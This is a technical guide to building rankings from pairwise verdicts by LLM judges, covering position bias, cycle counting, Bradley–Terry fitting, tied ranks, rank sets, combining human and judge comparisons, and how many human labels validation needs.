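Here a is 1 if item i appears first and -1 if it appears second, and b is the judge's preference for the first position. Suppose b is 0.5 and the true gap between C and D is 0.2. The judge would prefer C to D 67% of the time when C comes first, but 43% when D comes first. The order term accounts for this difference, leaving the true gap.

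Averaging the two percentages gives 54.7%, close to the true 55%. But the average understates larger gaps when the bias is strong. With a bias of 2, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.45 and a true gap of 2 looks like 1.05. Because the gaps shrink by different proportions, no single set of scores can match all the averages exactly. Averaging still gets the direction of each pair right and is usually good enough for a ranking. The order term is more useful when the analyst needs accurate gaps, or when some items appeared first more often than others.

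The order term can be estimated only if the comparisons distinguish order bias from quality. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and so on down a chain, always seeing the earlier text first. An order bias of 0.5 would then give the same results as each text being 0.5 better than the next. Cai and colleagues prove that, to separate the two, the comparison graph must be connected and contain a loop around which the order effects do not cancel. Showing just one pair in both orders creates such a loop.

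If every item is compared with the same baseline, and the baseline always comes second, position bias raises every other item's score by the same amount. This misplaces the baseline but does not change the order of the rest. A very strong bias can still harm the ranking by making nearly every verdict the same.

*DIAL* also uses human comparisons to correct the judges' scores. With few human verdicts, fitting a separate score to each of 300 essays produces large random errors. Rescaling one ranking shared by several judges produces much less random error because it requires estimating only one number, but it keeps any systematic difference between the judges and people. *DIAL* chooses how much weight to give each source by checking predictions against human verdicts left out of the fit.

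### Cycles in the judge's verdicts

Correcting for position does not remove every cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the fitted ranking can depend on which pairs the judge compared. Leaving out the comparison of C and A gives the order A, B, C, while leaving out that of A and B gives B, C, A. If the judge makes all three comparisons and the texts have no others, the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores.

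Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles of three with a formula from 1940. If every pair of n items has one verdict and item i has w_i wins, then

number of cycles = n(n-1)(n-2)/6 - Σ w_i(w_i - 1)/2

The first term is the number of groups of three items. The second is the number of those groups in which one item beats the other two. The remaining groups are cycles.

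Suppose the judge puts A first, B second and F last, but its verdicts on C, D and E form a cycle. The texts then have 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, so the formula gives 20 - (10 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1 cycle. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number, which is 8 for six items, so here it is 1 - 1/8 = 0.875. This cycle would leave C, D and E tied, but it wouldn't affect the other texts.

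When the judge has compared only a small sample of the pairs, the analyst can count cycles only in groups of three items whose three pairs were all compared. For large collections, the coefficient is about 1 - 4r, where r is the share of these groups that form cycles. Choosing winners by coin toss gives an r of 25% and a coefficient near zero.

Cycles are more common among items of similar quality, at least with a capable judge. In the study by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models compared clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23% regardless of how similar the models were, which suggests it could barely distinguish the answers. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained.

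A judge that always preferred the longer essay would produce no cycles, so a lack of cycles is not evidence of accuracy, as with sorted ratings. A ranking without cycles may also change on a second run. Pokharel and colleagues gave three small models pairs of families seeking housing help and asked which family was more vulnerable. Each run compared a random 40% of the possible pairs among 698 families.

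| Judge | Coefficient of consistency | Kendall's tau between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Qwen had the most cycles but the most repeatable ranking. The researchers advise that more comparisons will help if the coefficient is high but the ranking changes between runs, which is sound. They also advise that more comparisons will not solve the problem if the coefficient is low. This is too strong, because random errors on nearly tied pairs also cause cycles, and those errors average out over many opponents.

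They also found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as they included more families. This is expected whatever produced the verdicts, because they formed the smaller sets by removing families at random, which leaves the expected share unchanged. The share would fall only if the added families extended the range of vulnerability. The finding therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the judges' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which close pairs are harder.

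A practical check is to compare all 435 pairs among 30 essays and see where the cycles occur. Cycles among essays with similar scores are expected and mostly harmless, but cycles that include essays with very different scores point to a serious problem, such as a judge that applies different criteria to different pairs.

### Rewording the prompt

If a verdict depends on how the prompt is worded, asking in several ways can average out some of the error. Huang and colleagues tested this while ranking 20 language models on 80 questions in eight categories. They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each question, then had a judge compare all 190 pairs of models on each version, which gave 50 sets of verdicts per category. They kept the 25 sets with the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to random samples of 20 of these.

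Filtering raised the average rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with the smaller judge M-Prometheus-14B. For GPT-5, filtering helped in five of the eight categories, but nearly all of the average gain came from extraction and writing, because the smaller changes in the other categories cancelled out. A question may also produce many cycles because the models answered it equally well, so the filter could favour questions that separate the models easily.

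The paper also proves how many sets of verdicts a majority vote needs. Suppose each verdict is right with probability 1/2 + p, independently of the others. For a large number of items n, the majority vote recovers the whole order with high probability once the number of sets exceeds about

4 log n / log(1/(1 - 4p²))

Below this threshold, the majority verdicts will probably contain a cycle, provided the number of sets is also small relative to n. With 20 items, the threshold is about 42 sets if verdicts are right 75% of the time, and about 290 if they are right only 60% of the time.

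Keeping only sets with no cycles halves the threshold, but such sets can be rare. With 20 items and 75% accuracy, fewer than one set in 10²⁰ would have no cycles. The researchers therefore kept the sets with the fewest cycles. The theorem also assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that errors are independent. If a judge prefers long answers under every wording, adding more paraphrases won't remove that preference from the majority vote.

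The essays are fixed, but the teacher can reword the instruction to the judge. Asking about each pair with three different wordings, each with the essays in both orders, would give more independent evidence than repeating one prompt six times.

### Putting separate groups on one scale

Sometimes the judge can compare items within groups but not sensibly between them. In search, for example, it can judge which of two documents better answers a question, but comparing documents that answer different questions is harder. The fitted scores from different groups then have no common zero point, as with the zoo and taxi essays.

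*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a method for images that five experts both rated and compared. The comparisons set the order, and the scale comes from the ratings on which the experts closely agreed.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, do something similar with language models as judges:

1. For each search query, the judge scores documents in batches of ten. The researchers convert the differences between these scores into preferences and fit Bradley–Terry scores.
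2. The judge also answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. A second model uses these answers to put all the queries on one scale.

The second model comes from item response theory, which testing specialists use to compare students who answered some of the same questions. It predicts that document i for query j will pass criterion c with probability

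1/(1 + exp(-γ_c(τ_j θ_i + α_j - β_c)))

θ_i is the document's Bradley–Terry score within its query. β_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ_c is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. These two values are the same for every query. For each query, α_j moves all the scores up or down and τ_j stretches or shrinks them. The score on the common scale is τ_j θ_i + α_j.

Suppose γ and τ are both 1 and the teacher adds a criterion of difficulty 0, such as whether the essay answers an objection. If an average zoo essay passes 73% of the time and an average taxi essay passes 27% of the time, α is 1 for zoo essays and -1 for taxi essays. A zoo essay and a taxi essay that both scored 0.5 within their own groups would then score 1.5 and -0.5 on the common scale.

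Since τ_j is always positive, this step cannot change the order within a group. The yes/no answers would tie many documents if used alone, but here they only determine the position of each group as a whole.

The researchers checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people who could not see the scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The method ranked a useful document above a less useful one 91.0% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 65.1% for the benchmark's own yes/no labels. Part of that gap comes from ties, which are common with only two labels.

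The accuracy of the common scale depends on the accuracy of the judge's yes/no answers. If the judge applies a criterion more strictly to taxi essays than to zoo essays, the taxi essays will all score too low relative to the zoo essays. Human comparisons within each topic can't reveal this mistake, so the teacher would need some human grades or comparisons that cover both topics.

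## Deciding which differences in the final ranking to report

Sorting the scores fitted to the comparisons gives a total order, even where the data barely separate neighbouring items. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences to report.

For the six texts, a defensible ranking may be A, then B, then C, D and E tied, then F. Six total orders (3 × 2 × 1) fit this ranking, compared with 24 for the judge's raw ratings. Taking B out of the tie makes up most of the judge's shortfall, whereas ordering C, D and E correctly would raise agreement with new verdicts by only 1.3 points.

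Reporting an order for those three would also be risky. With ten verdicts on every pair, the standard error of the gap between C and D would be about 0.42, twice the gap, so the fit would put D above C about a third of the time.

### Merging ranks that the data do not separate

An analyst could simply tie any two items whose scores differ by less than some fixed amount. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, object that this doesn't test whether the difference could be noise. Their method instead treats the number of ranks as unknown and assumes that the data arose as follows:

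1. The number of ranks, R, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to N, the number of items.
2. Every way of dividing N items into R group sizes is equally likely.
3. Every assignment of items to groups of those sizes is equally likely.
4. Each group has one strength, σ, shared by all its items. Its prior is equivalent to giving the group one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent.
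5. Verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, using the group strengths.

The best ranking is the one with the highest posterior probability, which means the lowest value of

L = log N + log C(N-1, R-1) + log(N!/(n_1! × ... × n_R!)) + Σ log((σ_r + 1)²/σ_r) + Σ ω_rq log((σ_r + σ_q)/σ_r)

C(N-1, R-1) is the number of possible lists of group sizes, n_r is the size of group r, and ω_rq is the number of times items in group r beat items in group q. The last term measures how badly the ranking fits the verdicts. More ranks improve the fit, but each rank adds at least log 4 = 1.39 to the second-to-last term.

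Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so the software merges step by step:

1. Start with every item in its own rank and fit the strengths.
2. For each pair of neighbouring ranks, calculate how much L would change if they merged.
3. Make the merge that lowers L most, or raises it least, and refit the strengths.
4. Repeat until only one rank is left, then go back to the ranking with the lowest L.

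This procedure can miss the best grouping, because it never undoes a merge.

For the six texts, merging C, D and E reduces six ranks to four, which lowers the first four terms of L by about 2.3 in total. It also worsens the fit by about 0.043 times the number of verdicts per pair. So if the verdicts fell in exactly the expected proportions, the method would keep the three together up to about 50 verdicts per pair. Below about 12 per pair, it would also tie A with B.

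At 50 verdicts per pair, the standard error of the gap between C and D is still about 0.19, so there is roughly a 15% chance that the fit reverses them. The method would give them separate ranks anyway, because it adds a rank when that improves the balance between fit and simplicity, which is a weaker standard than 95% confidence in the order.

Morel-Balbi and Kirkley applied the method to contests for dominance in a wolf pack. It merged three groups of wolves into shared ranks: those that the ordinary model had ranked second and third, sixth to ninth, and eleventh and twelfth. They also simulated 50 players with only three true levels of strength. With very few matches, the method put everyone in one rank, whereas the ordinary model still produced 50 ranks. With many matches, the method found the three levels, but when these were close together, the posterior odds favoured the ordinary model's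 50 incorrect ranks. Comparing the two models' odds is therefore an unsafe way to decide whether ties are real.

Items may also be tied only because there are too few comparisons to separate them. In a simulation of 150 players who all had different strengths, the number of ranks grew slowly as matches accumulated. The prior, like a penalty, gives finite scores even to groups that no comparisons connect, so the analyst still needs to check first that the comparison graph is connected.

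### Leaving a pair undecided

Another approach is to let people decline to choose. In *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) model verdicts that include "I can't decide". As in Rao and Kupper's model of ties, they assume that people decline when the difference they perceive, s_i - s_j plus a random error, is between -λ and λ. The fit estimates the margin λ and the scores together. The analyst then ranks i above j only if the estimated s_i - s_j is larger than the estimated λ.

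If the margin is 0.5 and errors are distributed as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, readers would choose C over D 43% of the time, choose D over C 33% of the time, and decline to choose 24% of the time. Any margin between 0.4 and 0.8 gives the output recommended above for the six texts.

A margin of 0.9 ranks B above D and E but leaves C undecided against all three. The result is a semiorder that tied groups can't express. Eight total orders fit it, which Li, Nicholls and colleagues call linear extensions in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026). Counting linear extensions takes only a few multiplications with tied groups, but for partial orders in general, counting is feasible only up to about 40 items.

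More verdicts make the estimate of the margin more precise but don't shrink the margin, because it measures how close two items must be before people decline to choose. The margin is therefore a better guide to real ambiguity than the merged ranks, which tend to split as data accumulate. But some people may choose "can't decide" because they know neither item well, which would make the margin too wide. The margin can't be estimated if nobody had that option.

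Xu, Xiong and colleagues also derive conditions for controlling a false discovery rate, but they define it as the share of the pairs their method leaves undecided that really have an order. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the method ranks the other pairs correctly.

### Giving each item a range of positions

A rank set is the range of positions an item could occupy. The item's best position is 1 plus the number of items known to be above it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number known to be below it.

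| Text | Raw ratings | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2–5 | 2 | 2–3 |
| C | 2–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| D | 2–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| E | 2–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rank sets are easy to read but leave out some of what the analyst knows. In the last column, third is a possible rank for B and for D, although B is definitely above D. A Hasse diagram keeps this information with a line from each item to those directly below it. Here, lines would run from A to B and C, from B to D and E, and from C, D and E to F.

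*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses one such diagram to represent a set of possible orders, built to include the true order with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The paper also tests whether a particular item is among the top K, which is often all a user needs to know.

### Combining a few human comparisons with many from the judge

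Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, build rank sets from a large set of verdicts by a judge and a small set that both people and the judge have compared. They rank items by win rate, the chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen opponent:

1. Calculate each item's win rate from the judge's verdicts on the large set.
2. On the small set, measure how far the judge's win rates differ from the human ones.
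3. Correct the rates from the large set by this difference.
4. Estimate the uncertainty from both sets, and treat two items as separated only if their corrected rates differ by enough.
5. Count the items separated above and below each item to get its rank set.

Suppose the judge prefers B in 80% of 3,000 comparisons. On another 200, the judge prefers B in 78% and people prefer it in 70%. The corrected rate is 80 + (70 - 78) = 72%.

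The gain in precision may be small. If the judge and people agree on 80% of the shared comparisons, the standard error is about 3.2 points with or without the judge. Giving the judge's verdicts half weight lowers the standard error to 2.8 points, the same as with 260 human verdicts alone. The estimate becomes 0.5 × 80 + (70 - 0.5 × 78) = 71%. The method chooses this weight from the data.

If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human ones, adding the judge's verdicts to n human verdicts is equivalent to having at most about n/(1 - ρ²) human verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. At 0.2, adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human verdicts is equivalent to having at most 250 human verdicts.

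With a probability the user chooses, all the rank sets contain the true positions at once. This guarantee needs no assumption about how well the judge agrees with people, because a poor judge leaves the rank sets wide. But it is asymptotic, so it may fail with few human comparisons. The sampled people's preferences define the "true" positions, so those positions reflect any misunderstanding the people share.

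The comparisons must also pair items at random. Comparing items with similar ratings, as recommended in the previous section, pulls every win rate towards 50%. An analyst who also makes those comparisons should keep a separate random sample for this method.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 language models, using votes from Chatbot Arena and verdicts from three judges, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The method's rank sets were significantly more likely to contain the human ranking than those built from a judge's verdicts alone.

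The method is less suitable for hundreds of items. At 95% confidence, two items must differ by about 4.6 standard errors to be separated when there are 12 items, but by 18.5 when there are 300. Testing each of the 44,850 pairs among 300 items separately, and dividing the 5% error rate among them, would require a difference of only about 4.9 standard errors. This alternative still needs enough human verdicts for the bell-curve approximation to be accurate far into the tails.

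### How many human labels validation needs

The number of human labels needed depends on what the analyst wants to validate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for correcting a judge's average scores, with 15 as the absolute minimum. The analyst should choose the items to label at random and not tune the judge on them.

Finding which of two systems people prefer can take somewhat more. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems in which people clearly preferred one. For 15 pairs, 25 human votes were enough to identify the preferred system in at least 95% of resamples. Another seven pairs needed 50 votes, and the last needed 100.

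Two of the five judges, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, needed only 25 verdicts to reliably match the human direction on 22 of the pairs. The other three never reliably matched it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, at any sample size tested, so collecting more of their verdicts on those pairs would mostly make a wrong answer more precise.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a judge can stand in for a human rater. The test repeatedly resamples the items, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56. The paper found that about 100 items are often enough, each with at least three human labels.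 The same people don't have to label every item, so the test suits crowdsourced data.

Across 20 datasets and 18 judges, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Picking the best of several prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely, so the analyst should confirm the result on new items.

Passing means the judge is roughly as good as one more rater, which can be well below the human ceiling when raters are noisy. The labels may also differ because people read the criterion differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that validation usually reduces several human ratings to one correct answer, even for items with more than one valid interpretation. An analyst who keeps the individual labels can check for these differences in interpretation.

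| Purpose | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's average scores | At least 30 per condition |
| Find which of two systems people clearly prefer | 25–100 votes per pair |
| Check whether the judge can replace one rater | About 100 items, with three or more labels each |
| Settle a near tie such as C and D | About 270 verdicts on that pair |

### Whether a model can recognise an undetermined pair

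It may be tempting to give a language model the verdicts and ask which pairs they leave open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with lists of stated preferences among 100 items. A pair is determined if a chain of preferences connects the two items, such as A over B and B over C, and undetermined if there is no chain in either direction. With 150 stated preferences and chains of length nine for the determined pairs, the models' accuracy was:

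| Model | Undetermined pairs, open question | Undetermined pairs, "not enough information" offered | Determined pairs, open question | Determined pairs, "not enough information" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did well on undetermined pairs largely because they stopped searching early, so they also missed most of the chains that existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always picked a winner when asked an open-ended question, usually by comparing how many other items each item in the pair had beaten or lost to. Offering "not enough information" as an answer fixed this but made it abstain on most of the determined pairs. A test with only undetermined pairs would therefore have made three of these models look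 far better than they were.

Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to use them for this, because a simple graph search finds every chain exactly. The test also concerns logic rather than quality, so it can't measure whether a judge would notice that two essays are equally good.

### When a total order is necessary

Sometimes the user must choose between tied items. If the teacher can give prizes to three of the six texts, A and B win, and the last prize must go to one of the tied texts C, D and E. With two prizes or five, the tie would not matter. The analyst therefore needs to break only the ties that cross the cutoff.

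If a model is asked to select the top k items, its selection may hide a tie at the cutoff. Hosseini and colleagues gave models a ranking with such a tie and asked whether one of the tied items was in the top k. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When the models first listed the top k and then had to answer yes or no, they answered yes in 90–100% of cases.

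Software can also hide ties, because many sorting functions leave tied items in their original file order. If the file is alphabetical by surname, a tie for the last prize goes to the tied person whose surname comes first.

The teacher could instead break the tie in one of these ways:

- Use a second criterion announced in advance, such as the quality of the evidence.
- Hold a lottery and publish the procedure. For the last prize, this costs little, because only about 55% of readers would prefer C to a text drawn at random from the three.
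- Collect more human verdicts, if the prize justifies the expense.
- Pick the text with the highest fitted score. This is the best guess if the errors are random, but a small bias, such as a preference for longer essays, could decide the result.

A total order is also reasonable when mistakes do little harm, as in deciding which essays to read first. In either case, the teacher can publish the tied groups alongside the final order, so others can see which positions the tie-break decided.

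### What to include in the report

A report on a ranking should state:

- **The human comparison graph:** how many items, verdicts and raters there were, whether the graph is connected, and how many comparisons link any separate batches.
- **The human ceiling:** its estimated value on the test pairs, and the method used to estimate it.
- **The scale and how scores were read:** the full prompt, and whether each score is the likeliest rating, a probability-weighted rating or an average of several ratings.
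- **The tie rate:** over the whole collection, and within groups if the user will choose within them.
- **Agreement by size of human gap:** tie-adjusted accuracy in each band, with the number of pairs and the ceiling.
- **The undecided groups:** the rule that produced them, whether the cause is too few verdicts or divided readers, and how the analyst broke any ties.
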